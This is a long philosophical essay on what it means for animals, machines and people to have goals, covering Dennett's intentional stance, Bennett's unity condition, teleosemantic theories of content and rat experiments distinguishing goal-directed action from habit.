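The second step depends partly on the third. Suppose a group in a pub is discussing artificial intelligence while a television shows a football match. Everyone can see and hear both, but people who care only about the discussion will probably leave without knowing the score. As a rule of thumb, the predictor assumes that an agent believes the truths that are available from its experience and relevant to its interests. Nobody is perfectly rational or remembers everything, so the predictor starts from this ideal and revises downwards.

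The method works very well on the woman at the station. She has seen the timetable and wants to get to work, so she will hurry, and if the escalator is broken she will take the stairs. Her colleague can predict this without knowing anything about neurons.

Dennett concludes from such successes that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but one that an observer can discern only by adopting the intentional strategy and confirm only by seeing how well the strategy works. He therefore rejects both the idea that beliefs are items a good enough neuroscientist could find in the head and the idea that having a belief is like having style, which depends entirely on who is judging.

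The difficulty is that the method also works on a thermostat. We can say that the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it wanted the room to be at 65 degrees, perceived that the room was colder than that, and thought that closing the switch would help, and Dennett is willing to talk this way.

In 1983 Dennett recommended the intentional stance to scientists who study animal minds, in a paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The journal also published replies, including McFarland's *Intentions as goads* (1983) and the commentary in which Bennett used Taylor's idea. Bennett shared Dennett's hopes for the project, but complained that the stance would be only a preferred way of talking, "a kind of dim poetry", unless someone worked out what behaviour must be like to justify talk of beliefs and desires.

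### Bennett's unity condition

Chemical explanations can be more precise than explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, and their principles apply more widely. In a later paper, *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why anyone should ever prefer an intentional explanation. One answer is that chemistry can't explain some human movements, but he thinks nobody believes this any more. Another is that we often don't know the chemistry, so intentional explanations are a stopgap. A third is that we need no justification, because we are free to look at things however we like. Bennett thinks much of what Dennett writes sounds like this third answer, and that this answer is what allows intentional explanations of thermostats.

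His own answer is that an intentional explanation can group events that have nothing else in common. What he calls the unity condition permits talk of wants and beliefs only when they unify episodes that no single mechanical generalisation covers.

The thermostat fails the test because the rule for its switch already covers every case, and adding a desire for 65 degrees groups no further events together. A living thing can also fail. Bennett imagines a water animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. This feeds it, but one stimulus and one movement account for everything it does.

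A fox's behaviour might show such a pattern. The fox pounces on a rustle in the grass, digs where it smells a burrow, and knocks over a dustbin. The sounds and smells that set off these actions have no sensory quality in common, and the actions use different muscles. But in each situation the fox can do something that will get it food, and its actions all tend to get it food. Someone who sees this can make predictions like Bennett's "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which would be hard to derive from a list of stimuli and movements.

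The condition needs two adjustments to fit real animals. First, no animal does everything that would bring it food. Bennett points out that he could arrange to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times, and it would go hungry unless it learned of the arrangement. So the condition must be that the animal does something when it has *information* that doing it will bring food. Second, animals make mistakes, as when the fox pounces on a dead leaf and there is no food. Bennett therefore compares each situation with others that are relevantly similar for an animal with those senses, and asks whether the action would probably bring food if food were there.

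Observers can test the condition in this form. Suppose that a monkey always makes the same movement when it smells a leopard, and that the movement usually takes it out of danger. It may be avoiding leopards, or it may just be responding to a smell. To find out, researchers could give it another sign of a leopard, such as a sound, or arrange things so that its usual movement would not take it out of danger. The monkey may need several trials to learn about the new arrangement. If it then escapes in some other way, the leopard explanation accounts for its behaviour and the smell explanation does not. Bennett thinks it does not matter whether the link between smell and movement is innate or learned, and that no laboratory is needed if suitable cases occur in the wild.

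The same method can help determine *what* an animal wants. When the monkey calls, it may want its companions to believe a leopard is nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. Researchers can distinguish these only if a leopard sometimes makes it sensible to do something other than climb. Even if the monkey's calls fit all such cases, the safest conclusion is that it wants the others to do whatever suits the presence of a leopard. In 1983 Bennett thought there was little convincing evidence of intentionality in animals, and he blamed this on researchers' lack of a theory about which regularities to look for.

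Bennett's test also changes what was at stake between Taylor and Noble. Noble was right that a conceptual decision has to come first, since no experiment could force anyone to accept the unity condition. But once people accept it, they have to observe an animal to find out whether the animal meets it. Some researchers have since tried to turn the intentional stance into a statistical test for artificial agents.

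The condition has drawbacks, though. Bennett applies it to goals in general as well as to wants, so he would presumably have to deny that Rosenblueth's torpedo has a goal, because one rule linking error to steering covers all its turns. He also thinks a mechanistic explanation should be preferred even if it needs two or three rules to cover what one goal would explain. That leaves unclear cases between three rules and thirty, which he accepts by making the justification a matter of degree. He is clear that the condition concerns the complexity of behaviour, not the difference between animals and machines, so a machine with enough different ways of keeping a room warm could qualify.

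A harder problem arises if a neuroscientist finds a single circuit that is active during every hunt and causes the fox to choose whichever action is likely to get it food. Bennett doubts that physiology will reveal a single mechanism like this. If it did, his rule that the mechanistic explanation takes precedence would seem to imply that the fox had never wanted food. That can't be right. It would be much more natural to say that the neuroscientist had found out how the fox's wanting works. The rule is more plausible when the rival explanation is a simple link between stimulus and movement, as with the tentacles, because nothing in such a link could be a want.

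### Do intentions have any work left to do?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument raises a problem for anyone who thinks that a higher-level pattern can be a cause. Applied to the woman on the platform, it runs as follows:

1. The movement of her legs has a sufficient physical cause, a neural state N1.
2. Her intention to catch the train is not identical to N1, because she could have had the same intention with a different neural state.
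3. Events do not normally have two separate sufficient causes. There are exceptions, such as two marksmen who hit the same target at the same moment, but it would be absurd to think that every action is like that.

It seems to follow that N1 moves her legs and her intention does nothing. A defender of intentions could avoid this conclusion by denying the second premise and saying that her intention is identical to N1, but that would leave no separate higher-level cause to defend.

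The best-known reply, from philosophers such as Christian List and Peter Menzies, redefines a cause as what makes the difference to whether an effect occurs. If the woman had not intended to catch the train, she would not have run. But if N1 had not occurred, she might well have been in a slightly different state, N2, with the same intention, and she would have run anyway. So her intention, rather than N1, made the difference to whether she ran.

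Whether the neural state is the difference-maker depends on which effect we are asking about. If we want to know why her left calf tightened with exactly that force at exactly that moment, a small change from N1 to N2 might well have mattered, and the neural state is the difference-maker. Wilkes's remark about puzzles therefore applies to causes as well as explanations. The answer also depends on the facts about her brain. If any slight departure from N1 would have left her standing still, N1 would have made the difference to her running too.

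Kim's side can respond that making a difference isn't the same as producing an effect. Whatever we say about other possible mornings, on this one the neurons sent the signals that moved her legs. Similarly, a bridge is held up by its actual beams, not by the fact that other beams would have done just as well. The difference-making reply is a good reason to keep intentions in our explanations, but it doesn't settle whether they are anything over and above the physical. If N1, N2 and N3 are the only states in which she would have had the intention, then being in one or another of them makes the same difference as the intention does. A reductionist can say that having the intention is just being in one of those states.

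Noble now thinks that biology can support Taylor, whom he criticised in 1967. He argues that molecules move largely at random, and that the order needed to explain behaviour appears only at higher levels, which constrain what the molecules do. For example, DNA would be much less reliable without the cell, whose protein machinery corrects copying errors in stages, reducing them from about one in ten thousand to about one in ten billion. Noble concludes that it is mathematically necessary to include the higher levels in any account of a living system where they control the molecules.

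The example shows that an account of DNA alone would be incomplete. But Kim could easily accept this, because the proteins that correct the errors are molecules too. "Higher level" here means a larger physical system, and an argument that cells constrain molecules does not yet show that wanting to catch a train constrains anything.

### Useful patterns and real ones

A pattern can be useful for prediction without being what it seems. In the comments on the essay by jbkjr, Chris Leong gives the example of a metal ball that seems to act like an agent because a magnet is controlling it. If someone under the table uses the magnet to steer the ball around obstacles to a cup, the intentional stance will predict the ball's path very well. The pattern and the goal are both real, but the goal belongs to the person with the magnet. We can't learn whose goal it is from predicting the ball successfully,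 so we have to look under the table.

Another commenter, Rohin Shah, asks why a pattern that has held so far should hold in circumstances nobody has observed. He has AI systems in mind, but the point is general. The thermostat seems to want a room at 65 degrees until someone holds a match under it, and then it lets the room freeze. In reply, jbkjr says that a model of a system's beliefs and desires will carry over better to new situations if it reflects what actually causes the behaviour. That is surely true, and it means we need to know something about the inside of a system to judge how far to trust Dennett's stance, even though the stance doesn't mention the inside.

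Neither point shows that the patterns are imaginary. Martians intelligent enough to predict the woman's every movement during her week at the station from physics alone would still miss something true about her if they never noticed that shouting, waving and texting were interchangeable ways to hold up the train. Projectivism doesn't fit this case well, because any of the three would have worked, and that would be true even if there were no observers.

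Bennett suggests that Dennett drop the word "stance" because it makes him sound less of a realist than he is. He also separates two questions that Dennett's critics tend to treat as one: whether it can be true that someone believes or wants something, and whether there are any such *things* as beliefs and desires. A person can walk with a limp without having an object called a limp in her leg. Similarly, it could be true that the woman wants to catch the 8.10 even if no part of her brain is the desire to catch it. This fits Wilkes's view that everyday talk of intentions doesn't commit anyone to a physical item for each intention.

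If no evidence could settle which of two things an animal believes, Dennett and Bennett both deny that one of the two must still be right. On the pattern reading, the same should go for what Scheffler's cat is waiting for in front of the mousehole. Tugby, however, would say that the cat has a definite goal whether or not anyone can discover it. The pattern reading is easier to accept for cats than for people. The woman running past the coffee stall seems to know which of the two goals she has, even if she would behave the same way up to the last second.

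### Reduction or redescription

At this higher level, the pattern reading supports something closer to reducing intention to teleology than teleology to intention. To say what unites the fox's behaviour, Bennett has to mention getting food, an end state that the behaviour tends towards. He uses goals to say when we may speak of wants, and he treats desire as one way of having a goal, so it would be circular to then explain goals by wants.

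The reduction might still work if the intentions belonged to the observer, so that the fox has a goal because somebody finds it useful to treat it as wanting food. But that observer also has aims, which would require a second observer, and so on. According to jbkjr, even the beliefs and desires we notice in ourselves come from one part of the mind taking the intentional stance towards another part or towards the whole. That could stop the regress, but only if a part of the mind can model something without already having beliefs and desires. In that case intention isn't the foundation, because it depends on something simpler.

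Dennett himself tries to ground intentions in a system's origins. As Bennett reads him, a machine has desires only because of what its owners want it for, and an animal has them only because of what "Mother Nature" selected its features for. This brings back the maker reading, with natural selection as the final maker. Since natural selection has no intentions, goals would then ultimately rest on selected functions. Bennett objects that people attributed wants to one another and to animals for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection. He thinks the attribution is justified by how an animal behaves, or would behave, in different surroundings, not by how it came to be that way.

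Saying that the thermostat wants something only redescribes what it does, and adds nothing to the rule for its switch. Saying that the fox and the woman want something is also a redescription, in the sense that it adds no new force to the ones physiologists study, but it identifies what their varied movements have in common. That is a good reason to call their behaviour intentional, but it doesn't show that simpler goals depend on intention. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, thinks philosophers have made simpler cases harder to understand by treating human intentional action as the model for all agency, which makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary kinds.

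## Whether aiming at something absent takes a mind

A salmon may swim a long way towards the stream where it hatched, even if the stream dried up while the fish was at sea. In the nineteenth century, several astronomers searched for Vulcan, a planet they believed lay between the sun and Mercury but which never existed. A torpedo can follow the noise of a ship, but the salmon and the astronomers had no such signal from their targets, since no scent comes down the river from a dry stream bed and a planet that doesn't exist reflects no light.

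Okasha uses the dried-up stream against theories that define goals by feedback alone. A defender of the intentional view can use it too. In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano revived the term "intentionality" for the way mental states are directed at things, and he took it to be what separates the mental from the physical. A child can be afraid of a ghost although there are no ghosts, but she can't trip over one. Applied to the salmon, the argument runs:

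1. The salmon is heading for its home stream, although the stream has dried up.
2. A physical relation, such as being close to something or colliding with it, holds only between things that exist.
3. So heading for the stream is not a physical relation between the salmon and the stream.
4. The salmon must therefore be in some state that is about the stream.
5. Only minds have states that are about things, apart from items such as maps and sentences, which get their meaning from the minds that make or use them.
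6. Nobody made the salmon, so the salmon has a mind.

If this argument works, it also applies to salmon that reach their streams. Two salmon could swim side by side when only one still has a stream to return to, and their swimming may be exactly alike until they reach the places where they expect their streams to be. So if one needs a mind to aim at its stream, the other does too.

The third line doesn't follow in the salmon's case. Its stream once existed, and the fish learned its smell when young, so a causal chain runs from the stream to the fish. No such chain connects the astronomers to Vulcan. Neither Vulcan nor El Dorado exists, yet the astronomers were searching for Vulcan and not for El Dorado, so something about them must have made it a search for Vulcan.

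Another response is to explain the goal by what the animal would do. The salmon would enter its stream if there were water in it. This explanation has trouble with the cat at the mousehole, and it also gives the wrong answer for an animal that is reliably bad at something. Tugby discusses the philosopher Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that systematically misses and usually only wounds its prey. The bird's goal is to kill, but both what it does and what it would do suggest that its goal is to wound.

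The remaining premise is that only minds have states that are about things. Someone who rejects it can accept that the salmon has a state about the stream, and explain that state by goals and functions. This would reverse the reduction that the intentional view proposes.

### Wanting as a special case of having a goal

Bennett's scheme from the 1970s is one version of this reversal. He coined the word "registration" for when an animal has the information that some action would achieve its goal. An animal does what it registers as leading to its goal. Bennett treats desire and intention as special cases of having a goal, and belief as a special case of registration that differs from simpler registration only in degree. He suspected he hadn't drawn the line in quite the right place, but thought this mattered much less than the structure of the broader concepts.

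On this scheme, a want counts as a goal because it is a complicated member of a class that may include some quite simple states. If that is right, Woodfield was wrong to say that the watchman's stored coordinates count as a goal only by resembling a want.

A salmon at a fork in the river might register that turning left leads home, and turn left. But if its home stream has dried up, turning left no longer leads home, and Bennett is unclear about whether an animal can register something false. He first describes registration as applying to facts, so his account would not cover this case. Later he writes of what an animal "registers as being" a leopard-threatening situation, which allows for mistakes. But if salmon can register falsehoods, registration is already about something, and anyone who thinks that aboutness requires a mind will want an explanation of how a salmon's registration can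 have it.

### How functions allow for error

Explaining how a state can be wrong is surprisingly hard. Suppose a state of Joan's brain means "cat" because cats cause it, and one evening a small fox causes it. Joan seems to have mistaken a fox for a cat. But if the state means whatever causes it, it means "cat or small fox", and she has made no mistake. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), which surveys attempts to solve the problem using biological functions.

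A function can go unfulfilled. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even if it can't secrete any. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though very few do. So a thing can be for an outcome that never happens, even if nobody has that outcome in mind.

Teleosemantic theories use such functions to explain what mental states are about. The functions have to come from natural selection, learning or something similar. They can't come from a designer's intentions, as the function of a laptop's trackpad does, because the theories would then be explaining intentional states by other intentional states.

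The philosopher Ruth Millikan treats a representation as a message between a producer and a consumer that evolved or learned to work together. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger and wasted energy when there wasn't. The slap therefore means that there is danger here and now, and is false if there is none. Similarly, the direction and length of one part of a honeybee's dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. If a gardener has cut the flowers in the meantime, the other bees still fly to where the nectar was.

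Explaining the salmon's goal takes one more step, because selection favoured fish that returned to wherever they hatched but didn't determine which stream that was for this salmon. Millikan allows a new item to take its function from the mechanism that produced it. If salmon have a mechanism for storing the smell of the home stream, then this salmon's memory of the smell has the function of bringing it back to this stream. The memory keeps that function when the stream dries up, just as the damaged gland keeps its own.

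Vulcan is a harder case. The philosopher David Papineau holds that the content of a desire is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it. No desire to find Vulcan ever led to anyone finding it, so neither selection nor learning can have favoured the desire because of that effect. Critics have raised similar cases, such as wanting sunny weather or wanting to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that people build new desires out of concepts that got their content from older ones. An astronomer who has the concepts of a planet, an orbit and Mercury can combine them and look for something nobody has encountered. This reply still needs working out, but it points to a difference between astronomers and salmon, which can remember a stream that no longer exists but presumably can't invent one and go looking for it.

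### The frog and the pellet

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. It usually gets a fly, but if someone flicks a black pellet past, the frog snaps at that too. Some state of its visual system sets off the snap, and philosophers have argued for decades about what this state represents.

Millikan argues that the frog's signal represents frog food rather than a pattern of light on the retina. The signal's consumer is the set of motor mechanisms that shoot out the tongue, and their function is to feed the frog. They have done so only when the signal coincided with food.

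The philosopher Karen Neander thinks the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. Nothing in the frog's eye responds to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. She also thinks this fits the science better, because mainstream theories of vision hold that an animal represents the surface features of things before any deeper properties.

Some early discussions allowed a third answer, that the state represents a fly. The three answers disagree about when the frog has made a mistake:

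| What the state represents | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at an edible beetle | Snapping at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Frog food | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
| Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct | Mistake |

Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand and even their own limbs. So Neander's account allows for error, though not where most people would expect it.

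Millikan's answer may be too specific. A diseased fly wouldn't have helped the frog's ancestors, nor would a healthy one with a crow nearby, so perhaps the frog's state represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. She replies that the frog's visual system would then have to pick up some sign of infection or of crows, and it gets none, since being small, dark and moving is a sign of food but not of healthy food.

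The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, to illustrate his objection to Millikan's approach. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation caused some of them to enter a state they enjoy when they see red things. These kimu climb the nearest hill every morning to see something red, such as the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason selection favoured the mutation. Millikan's theory implies that a kimu's state represents a place free of snorf, and that the kimu doesn't want to see red at all. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

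Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But avoiding predators seems to be a reason why hill-climbing kimu exist, not a reason any kimu has for climbing. The flag supports Pietroski because it shows what guides the animal, which can differ from the benefit of the behaviour, as with Wright's plankton.

According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, this indeterminacy has been a major reason people think a naturalistic theory of content might be doomed. It is a weaker objection to the reply about absent goals. Even if no fact settles whether the frog's state is about food or small dark things, the state still isn't about elephants, so it may be vaguely about something without requiring a mind. However, the frog is no longer a clear example of aiming at something absent, because on Neander's reading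 the pellet is the sort of thing the frog was aiming at.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that teleosemantics explains only a poorer kind of relation between an animal's states and the world, and can't explain the richer kind that mental content involves. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection works only if teleosemantics has to meet two requirements. The first is that content can be true or false. The second is intensionality, which means that it matters how a state presents its object. For example, Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but didn't want to marry his mother, although they were the same woman. A salmon may well have nothing that fine-grained, but it needs only a memory that can be out of date to head for a stream that has gone.

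### A duplicate with no history

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. This copy, Swampman, has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from selection and learning, nothing in him has a function, so he has no beliefs or wants. Yet he would run for the 8.10 just as Davidson would. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* presents the intuition in words borrowed from Shylock, such as that he laughs if you tickle him. An informal survey of naturalistic philosophers, reported in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, found that this story was their most important reason for not accepting teleosemantics.

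Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts counts for little. They want to explain what thoughts are, as chemists explained what water is, and people can recognise water without knowing its nature. They can add that many philosophers already accept, for other reasons, that physical duplicates can have thoughts about different things. This second point doesn't fully answer the objection, because in those cases both duplicates have thoughts, while teleosemantics implies that Swampman has none.

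The philosopher Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics softens the result. It allows functions to come from natural selection, from individual learning, or from the way a behaviour has helped its owner survive. Swampman would therefore begin to acquire functions soon after leaving the swamp. He might start to want things within days, though nobody watching him would notice the change. Barandiaran and Rama's standards depend on how a living thing maintains itself now, so he could meet them immediately.

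The duplicate also suggests that a salmon's past affects its route only through the present state of its nerves. A fish with the same nerves and no past would turn at the same forks. If the salmon's memory is about the stream because of that past, then the fact that it is about the stream seems to have no effect on where the fish goes.

One answer uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which Pacherie applied to intentions. A smell triggers the salmon's turn to the left, but selection and learning are the structuring causes, because they explain why that smell now has that effect. The distinction explains well why the fish's steering works as it does. On this account, though, the objector's main point still holds, because the history shapes the mechanism but plays no further part once the fish is swimming.

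### Content that depends on future corrections

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, thinks that theories like Dretske's are wrong to look to the past to settle what a state represents. Dretske held that learning gives a state the function of indicating something, and that the state represents that thing. If indicating requires a perfect correlation, the content is definite, but then a learner can't make mistakes while learning, and real learners constantly do. If a looser correlation is enough, a bird's state may have indicated a housefly, a fly, prey and a small dark speck all at once, and nothing determines which of these it represents.

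On Buckner's view, a representation is about whatever in its environment the animal would most probably learn to track better by correcting its own errors. His example is his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, which suggests that her concept covered both. But children who make this mistake generally learn the difference. Buckner concludes that her concept already meant "cat" and that she was wrong about the tiger.

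This seems to make a later event determine what she means now, and to require her to know the right answer to detect that she is wrong. Buckner replies that error correction needs only evidence from the next moment. Someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack and have feathers. When it doesn't, the prediction has failed, and quacking may count for more next time. Some changes will be for the worse, but they cause further failed predictions and so tend not to last.

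He illustrates this with Gluck and Myers's model of learning in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Their network learns to predict its next input, but everything must pass through a middle layer with fewer units than the input has, so it can't store every detail. It learns to separate inputs that lead to different results and to merge inputs that lead to the same ones.

Merging could explain some apparent flashes of insight. In an experiment that Buckner ran with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber, ravens learned to steal an experimenter's hidden food after watching through a peephole. Later they hid their own food while a peephole was open and a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They guarded it as they did when another bird could see them, although they had no gaze to respond to. Buckner argues that the ravens had represented seeing all along, not just the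 direction of another bird's gaze, but some sceptics are unconvinced.

As the philosopher Jerry Fodor remarked, frogs are prepared to go on snapping at pellets forever. Buckner holds that if no amount of experience would teach a frog to ignore the pellets, it lacks this flexible kind of content. He leaves open whether it has a simpler kind, which comes from natural selection.

The theory may not solve the problem of Swampman, even though he would correct his mistakes just as Davidson did. Buckner's definition refers to "properly functioning" error correction, and the predictions draw on simpler contents that evolution and basic learning supply. If proper functioning and these simpler contents depend on history, the same problem arises for them.

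The theory also does little to explain how we can represent things that never existed. Correction can improve a child's grasp of cats because there are cats around, but it could never have put astronomers in better contact with Vulcan. It eventually led to general relativity, which explained the oddity in Mercury's orbit without another planet. It would be strange to say that astronomers were looking for general relativity when they searched the sky for Vulcan. Buckner does allow for a further level of content that depends on language and shared theories, and thoughts about Vulcan presumably belong there.

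### Representation without a subject

Okasha proposes a middle course, replacing Mayr's program with unconscious representation. Such a representation can be "sub-personal", meaning it belongs to a part of an organism and not to the organism as a thinking subject. For example, the system that keeps a person upright may represent the tilt of her head while she is thinking about something else. A representation can exist when the thing it represents does not, so it explains the case of the dried-up stream. Okasha adds that it explains why deliberate human action belongs with the other cases, since conscious representations are also representations.

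Proposals like this worry Tugby because simple systems don't seem to contain anything that literally represents a goal. Shea's conditions for representation are fairly easy to meet. The system must produce its outcome in response to a range of inputs, and normally selection, learning or past survival must have stabilised that outcome. The internal parts that produce the outcome must also correspond to the surroundings in a way the system can exploit. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the first condition, while one that also responds to light barely meets it. Anyone who finds it absurd that a plant might represent something will think these conditions are too weak.

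Okasha has conceded the point to the intentional side if that side claims only that some goals require states that are about something. But Woodfield's core cases involve wanting, and the numbered argument concludes that the salmon has a mind. A stored smell doesn't by itself establish either, since it needn't combine with beliefs or compete with other wants, and the fish needn't be intent on anything. In Bennett's terms, the salmon could have a goal and register how to reach it without having desires or beliefs.

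A critic could still object that nothing is a representation unless someone understands it. McFarland's phrase "most likely someone" suggests this view. Millikan's account of the frog shows how to avoid this requirement, because the user of the representation is a set of mechanisms for moving the tongue.

Some unreached goals don't require even this much. If a woman's kidneys fail and her blood becomes too dilute, we can explain what has gone wrong by the function kidneys were selected for, or by how the rest of her body depends on them. Nothing in her has to represent the missing 90 per cent, because every human kidney has much the same job. But two salmon in the same river can be heading for different streams, and if both streams have dried up, only something inside each fish can explain why their goals differ.

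## What animal experiments show about represented goals

A rat pressing a lever is a harder case than the two salmon, because the food is there and pressing produces it. A rat that presses out of habit and a rat that presses because it expects food behave alike as long as nothing changes. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something that would affect the behaviour of only one of them.

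### Dickinson's two criteria

Okasha sets out two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for distinguishing goal-directed actions from habits. The *goal criterion* requires an action to depend on whether the animal currently wants its outcome. The *instrumental criterion* requires the action to depend on its causal link to the outcome. If food stops depending on one action and starts depending on another, the animal must be able to learn this.

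Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, uses the example of switching on a light. Someone may flick the switch because she wants to read and knows what the switch does. Or she may flick it automatically whenever she enters a dark room, and keep doing so after the switch has broken. In that case her action fails the instrumental criterion. It would fail the goal criterion if she also flicked the switch when she wanted the room dark so she could sleep.

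An animal could appear to meet the goal criterion without representing any outcome. Hunger might just make it more active, so that it would press a lever more when hungry than when full, whatever pressing produced. A good experiment therefore has to connect a particular action with a particular food.

Edward Thorndike held that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, so a rat pressing a lever doesn't need to know what pressing achieves. Edward Tolman thought that the rat expects the food. Both theories could explain why a rewarded rat presses, and for decades psychologists had no way to tell which explanation was right.

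### Spoiling the food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type free, whether or not they pressed the lever. In one experiment the rats got the two foods on separate days, and in another the foods alternated within each session. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and others an aversion to the free food, by pairing that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

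When the rats next had access to the lever, it delivered no food. Those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been ill, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The groups differed in whether pressing had produced the food they now disliked, so the rats must have stored some information about which food came from the lever.

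Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, looked more closely at what illness changes. Sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. Eight received the illness-inducing injection straight after their only session with sugar. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. During that session, both groups performed each action about 5.5 to 7 times a minute.

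In the next day's test without sugar, the rats injected straight away performed the final action less often than the other group, but the earlier action just as often. A second experiment helped to explain why. All the rats fell ill straight after the sugar session, then half tasted the sugar again and the other half tasted only water. In a later test without sugar, the rats that had tasted the sugar again performed the earlier action less often than the others, but the final action just as often.

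Balleine and his colleagues conclude that the earlier action depends on a stored value for the sugar, which a rat updates by tasting it, while an action close to the reward responds more directly. Similarly, someone who was ill after eating oysters may happily order them a month later and discover only at the first mouthful that they disgust her.

Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed and pulled chains less even without this second taste. In his apparatus, the rats didn't have to push open a panel to reach the food, so Balleine and his colleagues suggest that pressing or pulling was the final action. If they are right, a rat can work for something based on an out-of-date value, much as a salmon can swim towards a stream that no longer exists.

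### Why the lever delivers nothing

Experimenters withhold the food when they test whether a rat is working for it. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat acting only from habit would press, get a disgusting pellet, and press less the next time because the pellet had punished the habit. It would soon behave like a rat that had known what to expect.

Because the lever delivers nothing during the test, the rat has no experience of pressing it and getting a pellet it dislikes. To press less from the start, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that this lever produces these pellets and that these pellets are nasty.

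The experimenters bring the food back in a later session to check that the aversion worked. In a 1980 experiment by Christopher Adams, which Nelson describes, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as other rats during the unrewarded test. They pressed less once the pellets returned, so they had come to dislike the pellets, but this dislike had not reduced their pressing during the earlier test.

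### How an action becomes a habit

Adams suspected that his rats had received too much training. In 1982 he compared rats that had earned 100 pellets, one per press, with rats that had earned 500 the same way. In the unrewarded test, the aversion reduced pressing after 100 pellets but not after 500. When pressing earned pellets again, the aversion reduced it in both groups.

Habits must depend on more than the number of times a rat has pressed the lever. Adams trained other rats to press about as often as the 500-pellet group while earning only 100 pellets. Their pressing still depended on the value of the food if the training was completed in two days, but not if it was spread over ten. Another group received most of its pellets free, with the lever withdrawn, and got no more practice than rats that had remained sensitive to the aversion. This group ignored the aversion too, which suggests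 that habits depend partly on how much of the food a rat has eaten.

The rule for earning food also affects whether a rat's pressing depends on the food's value. Pressing faster brings more pellets if a rat gets one after a certain number of presses, but few extra if a pellet becomes available only after a certain time. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that making the food unappealing reduced pressing only in rats trained under the first rule.

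Dickinson and his colleagues think that an animal keeps its action tied to the outcome only while it experiences a relationship between how much it does and how much it gets. A rat that presses at the same steady rate every day gets little experience of that relationship. Nelson's results fit this view, since his rats formed habits as their pressing became steady. Even after long training, they were sensitive to the food's value if he had disrupted their routine by changing the schedule or the size of the reward.

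Long training can also make rats fail the instrumental criterion. In a 1998 experiment, rats pressed two levers for pellets, and then began to receive free sugar solution every so often. Pressing one of the levers delayed the sugar. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press the delaying lever less, but rats that had earned 360 kept pressing both.

A rat that presses a lever out of habit may still know what the lever produces. Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in rats that had been trained for a long time. The rats' pressing became sensitive to the value of the food again. Inactivating a brain region is unlikely to have taught them what the lever produced, so they presumably already knew. A failed test therefore shows that the food's current value isn't controlling the action at that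 time, but it doesn't show that the rat has no representation of the food.

### Later results in rats, mice and people

Long training does not reliably turn goal-directed action into habit. Ruth Colwill and Rescorla gave rats extended training with more than one action and more than one reward, and the rats were still sensitive to the value of the food afterwards. Dickinson's group replied that an animal with several actions and rewards continues to notice which action brings which reward.

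That reply may be right, but researchers have found more exceptions. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats had at least 100 sessions of pressing for alcohol, with an average of one press in three rewarded. They still pressed less for alcohol after drinking alcohol than after drinking sugar solution. With the extra training, some rats had moved towards habit and others away from it. The review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies have found no habit even after extensive training.

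The beginning of the sequence is uncertain too. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* supports the original account, because mice with little training pressed less after filling up on the flavour of drink they had been earning than after filling up on another. But in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats that had eaten their fill of the food they were earning pressed less for it if they had had 16 training sessions, but not if they had had two or eight. The rats seem to have begun with something like a habit and only later come to press for the food.

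These studies make it harder to predict when an animal will act for a goal, but they don't weaken the evidence that it sometimes does. If habits are rarer than Adams's results suggested, rats may guide their actions by the value of the outcome more often than researchers thought.

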